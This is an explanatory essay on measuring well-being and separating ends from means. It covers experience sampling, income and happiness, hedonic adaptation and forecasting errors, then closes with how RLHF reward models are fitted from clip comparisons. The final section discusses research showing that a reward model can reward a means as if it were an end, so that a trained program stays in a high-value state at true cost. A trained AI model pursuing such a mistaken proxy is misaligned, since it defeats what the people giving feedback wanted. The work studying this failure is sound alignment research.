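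These results show that an activity can be better in one respect and worse in another, so a researcher who uses a single rating of "how it feels" is choosing which respect to measure without saying so. The results don't show whether anyone works for the sake of flow. To learn that, a researcher would have to find out who would keep working without pay.

### Desires that conflict with goals

Researchers can also use prompts to ask people what they want. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, prompted 205 adults, mostly students, in and around Würzburg, Germany, seven times a day for a week. Participants reported 7,827 desires, and 47 percent of these conflicted at least a little with another of the person's goals. People acted on about 70 percent of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17 percent of those they tried to resist.

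How strongly people felt a desire was not correlated with how much it conflicted with their goals. So an assistant that measures only how strongly someone wants something can't tell whether she would be glad to get it.

When a desire conflicts with a goal, people may value what they desire for its own sake and the goal only as a means. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, sorted people's reports of their desires by type and found that desires for sleep and leisure conflicted most with their goals. The goals people named most often were doing well academically, using time efficiently and getting things done. Using time efficiently is clearly a means, while many people want an afternoon off for its own sake. An assistant that always favored goals over desires would therefore sometimes sacrifice something people value for its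 own sake to something they value only as a means.

People who report few conflicts between their desires and goals may still be susceptible to temptation. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) notes that people with high self-control report fewer such conflicts, but may be no better than others at resisting temptation in the moment. One explanation is that they avoid tempting situations. For example, someone who loves cake may report few conflicts because they walk home by a route with no bakery.

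### Income and happiness

Money is the standard example of a means, so it might stop making people happier once they can buy what they want. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported something like this from a survey with more than 450,000 responses. Happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year, then leveled off. But the survey asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt happiness during much of it. Most people with high incomes said yes to nearly all the positive questions, which left little room for higher scores.

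Killingsworth found no such limit in 1.7 million momentary reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so the difference in happiness between people earning $20,000 and $60,000 was the same as between people earning $60,000 and $180,000.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then analysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) conclude that both earlier studies were partly right. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. It kept rising for everyone else, and rose faster above $100,000 for the happiest group.

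Two 2024 papers suggest that this compromise may not hold. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found only weak evidence that it levelled off, and if it did, it was above $200,000. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, searched for the best-fitting threshold and found a plateau above roughly $200,000 for both happy and unhappy people. However, only about 9 percent of the sample earned that much, and the data grouped them into three income brackets.

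The dispute concerns a small effect. In Killingsworth's data, typical happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* reports that some researchers have found no relation between income and daily happiness in time-use surveys.

Killingsworth's data hint that money helps people mainly as a means to control over their lives. When he compared people who felt equally in control, the slope of happiness on income fell from 0.105 to 0.027, a drop of 74 percent. Trouble paying bills accounted for 38 percent of the slope, and the two shares overlap. The drop may also arise partly because feeling happy makes people feel more in control.

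Income was also more closely related to happiness among people who said money was important to them. A miser who wants money for itself should be happier with more of it, and so should someone who wants it to pay for her daughter's education. Whether happiness levels off as income rises would not show which motive is typical, because a person can want money that doesn't make her happier.

### Wanting without liking

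Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have spent decades studying how wanting and pleasure can occur separately in the brain. They judge how much a rat likes a taste by its facial expression. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

Experiments on rodents suggest that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, affects how much animals pursue a reward but not how much they enjoy it. Psychologists had long thought that it produced pleasure. Berridge and Robinson destroyed almost all of the dopamine in certain parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without help, but when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues found that mice with unusually high dopamine went after a sweet reward more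 eagerly than ordinary mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Opioid drugs did increase the signs of enjoyment when Peciña and Berridge injected them into a tiny area of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain.

Berridge and Robinson use "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a pull towards a reward, often triggered by a sight or smell, that need not involve any belief that the reward will be good. They think addictive drugs make the brain system behind this pull oversensitive, so an addict may "want" a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

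The evidence on people is less direct. *Foods, Sex, and Drugs* describes a 2014 study in which people whose nucleus accumbens responded more to pictures of food also reported stronger desires for food in daily life. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that desire can grow without pleasure. Rats' facial reactions are also an indirect measure of what they feel.

If the theory is right, it creates a problem for the removal test. Like a desire for an end, the pull a smoker feels at the sight of a cigarette doesn't depend on beliefs about consequences, so he may still want cigarettes after he stops expecting any pleasure or relief from them. Strong pursuit is therefore weak evidence either that a person enjoys something or that he values it for its own sake.

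### What people think they are reporting

In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people what they had been thinking about when they answered broad survey questions about their happiness or life satisfaction. People gave most weight to the present and to themselves. But they gave enough weight to other times and other people that their answers can't count as pure measures of their own current well-being, which is how researchers often treat happiness ratings.

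An answer that includes the future mixes reward with value. Suppose a medical student is miserable but says she is fairly satisfied because she expects to love being a doctor. A reward model fitted to her answer as a rating of the present would count her enjoyment of being a doctor twice, once while she is a student and again after she qualifies. This conflation comes from the question rather than from her choices.

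Asking people "How do you feel right now?" works better for this purpose, but it still doesn't fully separate what they value for its own sake from what they value as a means. A worker who spends her pay on a holiday may feel wonderful on payday because she is looking forward to the beach. Her pleasure belongs in the record of her day, but it doesn't show that she wants money for its own sake. It would probably vanish if she learned that the borders had closed.

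### Is good experience the only end?

Experience sampling shows whether people have good experiences during an activity. If good experiences were the only things people wanted for their own sake, it would also show how far each activity gives them what they ultimately want. Kahneman and colleagues do not assume that they are, and say their theory applies only where a separate value judgment has made experience a relevant standard. That judgment is much easier to make about a colonoscopy than about a marriage.

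Hedonists have some good arguments. If you ask a woman why she plays tennis, her reasons may well end with enjoyment, and it would be odd to ask why she wants to enjoy herself. Pleasure also helps explain how people acquire their desires, since a child who enjoys her first strawberry will want another. And when someone gives up an evening to help a friend, a hedonist can say she would have felt guilty otherwise.

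This last argument is too easy, because a hedonist can always suppose some feeling that would explain what a person did. The eighteenth-century philosopher Joseph Butler raised a deeper objection. People often enjoy getting something because they already wanted it. A football fan enjoys her team's win only because she wanted the team to win, so the pleasure can't be the whole reason for her desire. Butler's point works less well for the strawberry, which tastes good even to a child who has never wanted one.

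In 1998, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson added an evolutionary argument against hedonism, the view that people ultimately care only about their own feelings. A parent who cared only about her own feelings would look after her baby only when she expected doing so to make her feel better, and the baby would suffer whenever she wrongly expected that it wouldn't. A parent who also wanted the baby to be well would have a second reason to act. Sober and Wilson think natural selection would probably have favoured having both motives, because the care would be more reliable. Critics reply that strong enough feelings could be just as reliable, so the argument makes hedonism less likely without refuting it.

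The earlier surveys on the experience machine and on choosing against one's own predicted happiness also suggest that many people want more than good experiences. If so, ratings of how an activity feels can't show whether someone values it for its own sake or only as a means. A woman who gives running a high rating, for example, may run for her health and happen to enjoy it. But if she keeps choosing something she knows she dislikes, and habit or compulsion doesn't explain it, she must want something other than how it feels at the time.

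### Training a system on momentary ratings

Suppose an assistant tries to raise Ruth's daily score and judges each activity only by the ratings she gives during it. She rates homework with her son at 2 and television at 4, so replacing the homework with television would raise her score from 2.8 to 3.0.

The assistant would make a similar mistake about effort that brings benefits later. Suppose Ruth considers giving up 300 hours of television to study for a better job, and would rate studying at 2. She would lose 300 × 2 = 600 points. If the new job then raised her rating at work from 2 to 3 for six hours a day, she would gain 6 points a day and make up the loss in 100 working days. An assistant that looked far enough ahead could count this gain, but one that learned from a few weeks of ratings would count only the loss.

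Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in the case of caring for others, because much of the benefit goes to someone else. In Engeser and Baumann's study, social duties, which included looking after children, were more stressful than any of the other 17 kinds of activity, including waiting. They also scored lower on happiness than watching television or listening to music (4.75 against 5.21). Only 72 reports fell into this category, so the exact figures are uncertain. Few parents would take these results as a reason to spend less time with a sick child.

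The assistant could add the son's ratings to Ruth's, which would count his happiness but not everything she wants for him. She may want him to be honest even when lying would make him happier, and she may want him to do well after her death, when she will have no feelings to report. If the assistant had only their ratings, it would suggest television instead of the hour she spends on homework with him, which neither of them enjoys. It could learn what else she wants for him by asking why she spends that hour on homework.

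## Hedonic adaptation and mistaken forecasts of happiness

A rating also depends on when someone gives it. Ruth might be delighted with a better job in her first month but feel much as she used to after a year in the same job. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's happiness to move back towards its earlier level after a change in their lives. Someone who has adapted to a thing may have stopped caring about it or may still want it as much as before.

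*Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) traces the idea of hedonic adaptation to research on perception. In the 1940s Harry Helson proposed that people judge an object heavy or light by comparing it with an average of what they have lifted before. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this to happiness in 1971. On their account, a pay rise feels good because it is more than the person is used to, but it also raises what she is used to, so the pleasure fades. They called this the hedonic treadmill. If they were entirely right, nothing could be a means to lasting happiness, and anyone who pursued money or marriage for that reason would be mistaken.

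### Lottery winners and accident victims

In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners, 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness 4.00, the comparison group 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The winners also reported less pleasure than the comparison group from everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

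People have read far more into these figures than they support. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cites the study to answer "No" to the question of whether a lottery can buy happiness. But a study with 22 people in each group would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. Lottery winners rated themselves more than a point happier than paralysed accident victims did on a five-point scale, yet others say the study showed that the two groups were equally happy. The accident victims did rate themselves above the middle of the scale, which many readers would not have expected.

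The study's design is a bigger problem than the numbers, because adaptation is a change within a person and Brickman and colleagues interviewed each person only once. They could ask the winners how happy they had been before, but people's memories of past happiness are unreliable. The winners may have been unusually cheerful or gloomy to begin with.

### Following the same people for years

Panel studies avoid this problem by surveying the same people every year, so that researchers have ratings from before an event as well as after it. Many of the best-known results come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which began in 1984. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used its data for 1991 to 2004 to estimate how far people's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, differed from their own level more than three years before an event:

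| Event | Year before | First year after | 2–3 years after | 5–6 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −0.45 | −1.24 | −0.20 | +0.02 |
| Unemployment | −0.22 | −0.82 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Disability | −0.54 | −0.65 | −0.46 | −0.29 |
| Marriage | +0.25 | +0.35 | +0.10 | +0.07 |

Widowed people recovered completely on average, while people with disabilities had regained only about half of what they lost. The unemployment figures include people who soon found work. Among the few who stayed unemployed for at least five years, Odermatt and Stutzer found no adaptation.

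The results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. People are already happier in the year before their wedding and less happy in the year before their spouse dies, presumably often because of illness. If Odermatt and Stutzer had used the year before the wedding as their baseline, marriage would seem to raise satisfaction by 0.10 points at first and to lower it by 0.18 five years later.

Other analyses agree on the broad pattern but not on every event. Using twenty years of the German data, Clark, Diener and colleagues could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, but found little sign that men adapt to unemployment. This does not show that people adapt completely to the other events. Richard Lucas concluded from German and British panels that people do not fully recover from divorce. According to the Association for Psychological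 Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, he found that people return to their earlier level of happiness within a couple of years of marrying. In a 2007 study of disability, Lucas reported drops in satisfaction of 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, with little adaptation afterwards.

Averages can also make people look more adaptable than they are. If marriage permanently raised happiness by one point for half of couples and lowered it by one point for the other half, the average would not change, though nobody had adapted. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years and found a similar pattern. Average happiness moved back towards the baseline after people married or lost a spouse, but those who had reacted strongly at first were often still far from their baseline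 years later.

The results also depend on which kind of happiness researchers measure. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and eight events, four in the family and four at work. For most events, the effects on people's judgments of their lives were stronger and more consistent than the effects on their feelings. Luhmann and colleagues could not explain the differences between events by whether an event is supposed to be desirable.

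### What Swedish lottery winners gained

Lotteries allow a cleaner test, because among people with the same tickets, chance decides who gets the money. In 2016, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players, 5 to 22 years after the draws. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor. According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, these big winners were more satisfied with their lives than small winners and non-winners, and this advantage had not shrunk after ten years. They were only slightly happier, and that difference could have been due to chance. In their 2020 paper, Lindqvist and colleagues report that the effect on happiness was significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction, so the gap between the two effects is probably not due to chance.

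The winners were much more satisfied with their finances but no more satisfied with their health, friends or family. Most had kept a good part of the money, and many had cut their working hours. Lindqvist suggests that people answer questions about happiness based on how they feel at the moment, and questions about life satisfaction based on whether they have what they think they can demand of life.

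If he is right, life satisfaction can reflect things people want apart from how they feel. But it doesn't separate ends from means any better than happiness does. A winner who counts her savings when she judges her life may value them only for the security they bring.

### Expecting the feeling to last

People can fail to foresee that they will adapt to an event, even though they have adapted to many others. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure (a permanent post). The professors expected a refusal to leave them less happy for years. But former assistant professors who had been refused tenure in the previous five years were about as happy as those who had received it. However, the forecasts and the reports of actual happiness came from different people, and those most upset by a refusal may have been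 less willing to reply.

In one experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, students applied for a job and learned that they hadn't got it. Some were told that a single person had decided, which made the verdict easy to dismiss, and others that a panel had. Both groups expected to feel equally bad, but ten minutes later the students rejected by one person felt better than those rejected by a panel. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people overlook how good they are at explaining away bad news, and called this immune neglect. A related error is the focusing illusion, in which people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, argue that both this illusion and the failure to foresee adaptation distort forecasts of happiness.

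Part of the apparent error may come from how the questions are worded. Asking a student how she will feel in general after failing an exam makes her think about failing, so she may answer how she will feel *about the exam*. When the researcher asks weeks later how she feels in general, without mentioning the exam, she thinks about her whole life. In 2012 Linda Levine and colleagues found that people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about an exam grade and an election. They overestimated only when they predicted their feelings in general and the later question did not mention the event. Timothy Wilson and Gilbert disputed this in 2013, maintaining that the bias is real.

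The German panel is useful here because its questions don't mention any event. After rating their present life satisfaction, people said how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the forecasts people made in the first interview after an event with what the event had done to their satisfaction five years later. They measured both changes from the person's own usual level:

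| Event | Change in forecast | Actual change after 5–6 years | Share of adjustment not foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −0.62 | +0.02 | 50% |
| Unemployment | −0.38 | −0.16 | 33% |
| Unemployment after a plant closed | −0.63 | −0.14 | 52% |
| Disability | −0.49 | −0.29 | 56% |
| Marriage | +0.20 | +0.07 | 48% |

The last column shows the error divided by the actual recovery. Newly widowed people were 1.24 points below their usual level and rose to 0.02 above it, a recovery of 1.26 points. Their forecasts were too low by 0.64 points, about half the recovery, so they expected to feel better but underestimated how much.

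A widow's forecast may have been too low because she didn't expect to find a new partner, rather than because she underestimated how well she would cope alone. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore looked separately at people who were still widowed five years later. Their forecasts were too low by almost the same amount, 0.63 points, which suggests that they adapted more than they had expected. People who were still disabled had also been too pessimistic.

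The results for the other events are less certain. The errors for disability and marriage were only marginally significant, and the error for marriage shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer kept only people who had given both a forecast and a rating five years later. They found no consistent error after separation or divorce. People might also have made forecasts close to their current rating without thinking about the future. But recently separated people rated their current satisfaction 0.60 points below their usual level and forecast no lasting loss, so they, at least, were not just repeating their current rating.

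Odermatt and Stutzer also checked for the problem that Levine and colleagues had raised. In some years the survey asked about changes in the family just before the satisfaction questions, and this made no detectable difference to the forecasts. The errors were also no smaller among people who filled in the questionnaire alone, with no interviewer to impress. The study is still limited as evidence about choices, because respondents made their forecasts after the event, while a couple deciding whether to marry have to forecast before it, with less information.

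### Why Ruth's promotion didn't make her happier

Suppose Ruth wants a promotion. She rates her happiness at 7 out of 10 before she gets it, at 9 in the first month and at 7 again two years later. She may have wanted the promotion as a means to happiness, in which case it failed. She may have wanted it for its own sake, perhaps because she cares about running a department well, and never expected it to make her happier. Or she may be happier than she was but have higher standards, so that she now rates as a 7 a level of happiness she would once have rated as an 8.

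Frey and Stutzer (2004) argue in *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility* that people commonly make the mistake of pursuing happiness through means that don't bring it. They think people neglect adaptation and therefore put too much effort into income and status, and too little into family, friends and hobbies. Their evidence from commuting fits this argument, but it concerns people in general, so it can't show why Ruth wanted to be promoted.

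One way to find out is to tell her about adaptation before she applies. If she wanted the promotion only for lasting happiness, she should want it less once she believes the happiness will fade. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes similar experiments on ill health. Ubel and colleagues asked people to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg.

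In a further study, the researchers asked some people to do this exercise and others not to, then asked both groups what they would sacrifice to avoid paraplegia, an amputation, chronic pain or a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag). Half the people said what risk of death they would accept for a cure, and half said how many years of life they would give up. The exercise did not significantly change either answer for any of the four conditions. So people seem to want to avoid disability for reasons besides unhappiness, though the exercise may have changed their expectations too little to affect such large sacrifices.

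Patients already know what their condition is like, so their trades are better evidence. Loewenstein and Ubel report that colostomy patients had similar moods to other people. But when asked to imagine that they had 120 months to live, the median patient would give up 18 of them to spend the rest without a colostomy. Many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys. Yet when dialysis patients and healthy people reported their moods at random moments for a week, the differences were small.

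The disability puzzle is that people who seem about as happy as anyone else would give up a great deal to be rid of their condition. The panel studies make this less puzzling, since they show that disability does lower life satisfaction for years. The comparison of moods also has the same weakness as Brickman's study, because it compares patients with other people instead of with their own earlier selves. Random prompts will usually miss short spells of distress, just as they would miss the brief, sharp grief that Loewenstein and Ubel describe in people who have lost someone young.

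Patients can also be wrong about life without the illness. In 2008 Dylan Smith, Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues reported that kidney patients overestimated how much a transplant would improve their quality of life. Patients may therefore be willing to give up some of the months for happiness they would not gain. Loewenstein and Ubel think the rest reflects things that mood does not capture, such as the range of activities open to a person. On that view, a colostomy patient partly wants to be able to swim or travel without planning around the bag, and she may want that for its own sake or as a means to seeing her friends.

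A 2004 study of dying gives a clearer case of people caring about more than the sum of their good and bad moments. Cindy Bryce, Loewenstein and colleagues described patients who spent their last 30 days in intensive care, and asked how much shorter a life could be and still be as good overall if that month went better. The median answer was 8.3 months when pain, control, treatment decisions and support for the family all improved. If a healthy month counts as 1 and a month of being dead as 0, raising the last month from 0 to 1 would be worth one month of healthy life. For the improvement to be worth 8.3 months, the original last month would have to count as −7.3. It seems more likely that people care about how a life ends, though the trade was imaginary and concerned somebody else.

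### Checking for a shift in the scale

None of this evidence helps if Ruth now means something different by a 7. A researcher could check this by asking her to rate other things on the same scale. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which people with and without diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia, before rating the illness. If patients had become more generous with the scale, they should have given everything higher ratings than healthy people did. But they rated only their own illness as less bad, and they also ranked it as less severe relative to the other circumstances, which a general shift in the scale can't explain.

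Scales do shift in some cases. Older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do, and so report less decline than they would on a fixed scale. Researchers therefore have to test for a shift each time. Odermatt and Stutzer did this by comparing people's ratings of their lives with their later ratings of the same period. Suppose Ruth rated her life a 7 last year. If she now rates that year a 5, either her memory or her scale has changed. If she still says 7, it is more likely that neither has. The two ratings did not differ significantly for widowed or unemployed people. Odermatt and Stutzer could not run a useful test for disability or marriage, because the people for whom they had the necessary data showed no clear adaptation to explain.

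Politeness or bravery can also distort ratings without any change in the scale. In another study, Ubel and colleagues telephoned people with Parkinson's disease. They told half that the call came from their clinic and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction, so the patients were apparently not overstating their satisfaction to their doctors.

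If Ruth's scale is stable, the researcher can ask whether she would go back to her old job at her old pay. If she would, the promotion was probably a means that failed. If she wouldn't, she may value the work itself, but she may also need the money for her son or dislike the embarrassment of stepping down. The researcher would have to rule out those consequences too, at least hypothetically.

### Asking before and asking after

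What an AI system learns from Ruth's judgments depends on when it asks. Before the promotion, she might predict a 9, without allowing for adaptation. An assistant that relied on this prediction would push her towards one promotion after another, each of which would make her happier for only a few months. Two years later, she reports a 7. An assistant that relied on this report would conclude that the promotion was worth nothing to her, which would be wrong if she had wanted it for its own sake.

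Relying on later ratings is more dangerous for losses. Loewenstein and Ubel warn that a government guided only by experienced utility might treat a rise in paraplegia as no loss, since people would largely get used to it. An assistant that relies on ratings could make the same mistake. If Ruth adapts to seeing less of her friends, her ratings will recover, and the assistant will have no reason to protect her evenings for them. Relying on forecasts has drawbacks too. Loewenstein and Ubel point out that in Britain, decisions about paying for new drugs draw on what members of the public say they would give up to avoid an illness that most of them have never had.

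Loewenstein and Ubel favour telling people what life is like for those who have adapted and then letting them choose by whatever standard they like. An assistant could tell Ruth how people in similar jobs felt two years after a promotion and ask whether she still wants hers. If she does, and she believes the figures apply to her, her answer no longer depends on expecting to be happier.

Information does not correct every mistake. Ubel and colleagues asked people to choose between two hypothetical operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80 percent of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20 percent died. With the second, 16 percent died and 4 percent survived with a complication such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. More than 90 percent of people said they preferred every complication to death, yet most chose the operation with more deaths. A system that relied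 on that choice would infer that they would rather die than live with a colostomy.

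## Experiments with reward models that reward the means

Developers who train programs on human feedback often show people two short pieces of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. People seem to consider where each piece is leading as well as what happens within it, but developers usually assume that they compare only what happens within it. A reward model fitted on that assumption can reward a means as if it were an end.

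### Comparing short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although nobody had a clear idea of how to write a reward function for one.

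The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to each moment of behaviour. It scores a clip by adding up the numbers for the moments in it. Researchers call this sum the partial return, because the clip is only part of a longer course of events. The model then predicts

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(partial return of clip 1 − partial return of clip 2)

where σ is the same logistic function as in the example of Alice's dinners. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the network until it makes people's actual answers as probable as possible. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. An answer that the model thought 80 percent likely adds a loss of 0.22, and one that it thought 50 percent likely adds 0.69. The program in training then learns by trial and error to collect as much of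 the predicted reward as it can.

Partial return is the sum of the rewards within a clip, so it leaves out anything that happens afterward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who compares clips of chess games and cares only about winning. She will often prefer a clip in which the program captures the opponent's queen, because that makes a win more likely. A model based on partial return can fit her preference only by rewarding the capture itself. A program trained on that reward might capture the queen when it could have won the game instead.

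### A crash or a scrape

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out in danger of crashing and escapes with a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, even though only that clip shows any damage.

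Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Marklund and Van Roy proposed that people compare them by bootstrapped return, which adds what they expect to happen next. When no chance is involved, the formulas are

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

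Here V\* is the value of a state for someone who does everything right from then on, and V is whatever value the person judging the clip believes it has. People prefer low regret and high bootstrapped return. To put numbers on the example, suppose a scrape costs 1 point and a crash costs 100:

| | Speeding towards the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Value at the end | −100 | 0 |
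| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 − 100 = −100 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

If people judged by partial return, they would 73 percent of the time choose the car that is about to crash. Under either of the other models, they would almost never choose it.

Regret and bootstrapped return can disagree when the clips start from different situations, because regret measures how well someone acted and bootstrapped return measures how well things are likely to turn out. Suppose one driver is already in a skid that will lose them at least 40 points and handles it perfectly, while another starts out safe and carelessly causes 5 points of damage. The first driver's regret is 0 and the second's is 5, so the regret model ranks the first higher. Their bootstrapped returns are −40 and −5, so ranking by bootstrapped return puts the second higher.

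The two models also treat mistaken beliefs differently. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot that has to reach some treasure quickly in a grid of squares. One clip shows it moving to the left edge, which is a dead end. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot will reappear on the right-hand side, next to the treasure, will prefer this clip. A program that has the real layout and uses the regret model assumes that she knows the layout too, so it infers that she likes something at the left edge. With bootstrapped return, it can attribute her preference to a high V at the edge and leave the reward there unchanged.

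A program can separate the two because reward counts for every moment in a clip, while V counts only for the end. This helps with the worker whose money always led to a holiday. Suppose she compares a clip of payday followed by a holiday with a clip of the holiday alone. Both end in the same place, so V cancels out, leaving only the reward for the money. She should choose each clip half the time if money is worth nothing to her in itself, and the clip with payday more than 99 percent of the time if it is worth 6 points. But she has to judge the second clip without imagining that payday came before it, which may be hard.

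Marklund and Van Roy prove that enough comparisons of clips will reveal a reward function that ranks whole futures as the person does, even if her beliefs are wrong. Their proof assumes that some reward function can express her preferences and that she imagines what follows each clip in one consistent way. The method also works if people judge by partial return, because the program can then set V to zero. But if people judge by bootstrapped return, a program that assumes partial return will generally learn the wrong reward.

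### People judge a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested how people compare clips. They taught people recruited on Mechanical Turk to play a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the game. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, and there were coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. After driving the van, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Knox and colleagues excluded people who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

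Because the experimenters had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. The regret model predicted people's answers with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57 percent to the answer a person gave, while partial return assigned it 54 percent and guessing 50 percent. The improvement is modest, and neither model predicts individual answers well. In a more direct test, which compared pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with correlations of at least 0.3.

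Knox and colleagues then fitted a reward function under each assumption and worked out how the van would drive. With about 180 comparisons or more, both assumptions led to nearly perfect driving. With 18 to 90, the regret assumption did so more often. Partial return also had an advantage, because the experimenters had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, it produced a van that drove worse than one moving at random.

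So a wrong assumption about how people choose may do little harm if there are enough well-chosen comparisons and the van stays on the map that people saw. In other tasks, even unlimited data do not help.

### When the fitted reward is a value

Marklund and colleagues worked out what happens when people judge by bootstrapped return but a program assumes partial return. In the simplest case, each comparison shows two single moves from the same state s₀, one to s₁ and the other to s₁′. The person compares r(s₀) + V(s₁) with r(s₀) + V(s₁′). The program explains her answer by comparing r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) with r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁′), where r̂ is the reward it is fitting. The starting state cancels on both sides, so a perfect fit requires

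r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′)

If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. Every state that is a good means to an end then gets a high reward, as if people valued it for its own sake. In longer clips, every moment before the last counts only for its real reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

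Marklund and colleagues show how much damage this can do in an example with only three states: the start, the middle and the goal. Each attempt to leave the start succeeds 1 percent of the time. From the middle, the program can stay where it is or move on to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the start. It loses 1 point for each step in the middle and gains 20 for each step at the goal. A full round takes 102 steps on average (100 at the start and one at each of the others) and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

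Now suppose that a proxy reward function gives the middle 1 point instead of −1. A full round earns 21 proxy points, or about 0.21 per step, but a program that stays in the middle earns 1 per step. It therefore stays there forever, at a true cost of 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result. The table also gives the reward that the program would learn from people's comparisons of single moves, with the start set to zero:

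| | True reward | Proxy | Reward fitted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |
| Goal | 20 | 20 | 19.8 |
| Average per step, moving on | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average per step, staying in the middle | −1 | 1 | 18.6 |

The middle gets 18.6 points in the last column because it is only one step from the goal. But any reward above about 0.2 for the middle (1 percent of the reward for the goal) is enough to make staying there the better choice. A mixture of 93 percent true reward and 7 percent value is also enough.

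The people who made the comparisons did not want the program to stay in the middle. They would choose moving on over staying about 77 percent of the time, and the fitted reward predicts this correctly. The error appears only when the program adds up the fitted rewards over many steps, because it then counts the prospect of reaching the goal once for every step it spends in the middle.

The mistake does so much harm here for two reasons. The program cannot often reach the goal, where the reward is high, and it can easily stay all the time in the middle, where the value is high but the true reward is well below average. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other environments with both features, but they prove it only for this one. Their definition of conflation also requires the learned reward to be an exact mixture of reward and value, apart from its scale and a constant, and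 they say real reward models are unlikely to meet this requirement.

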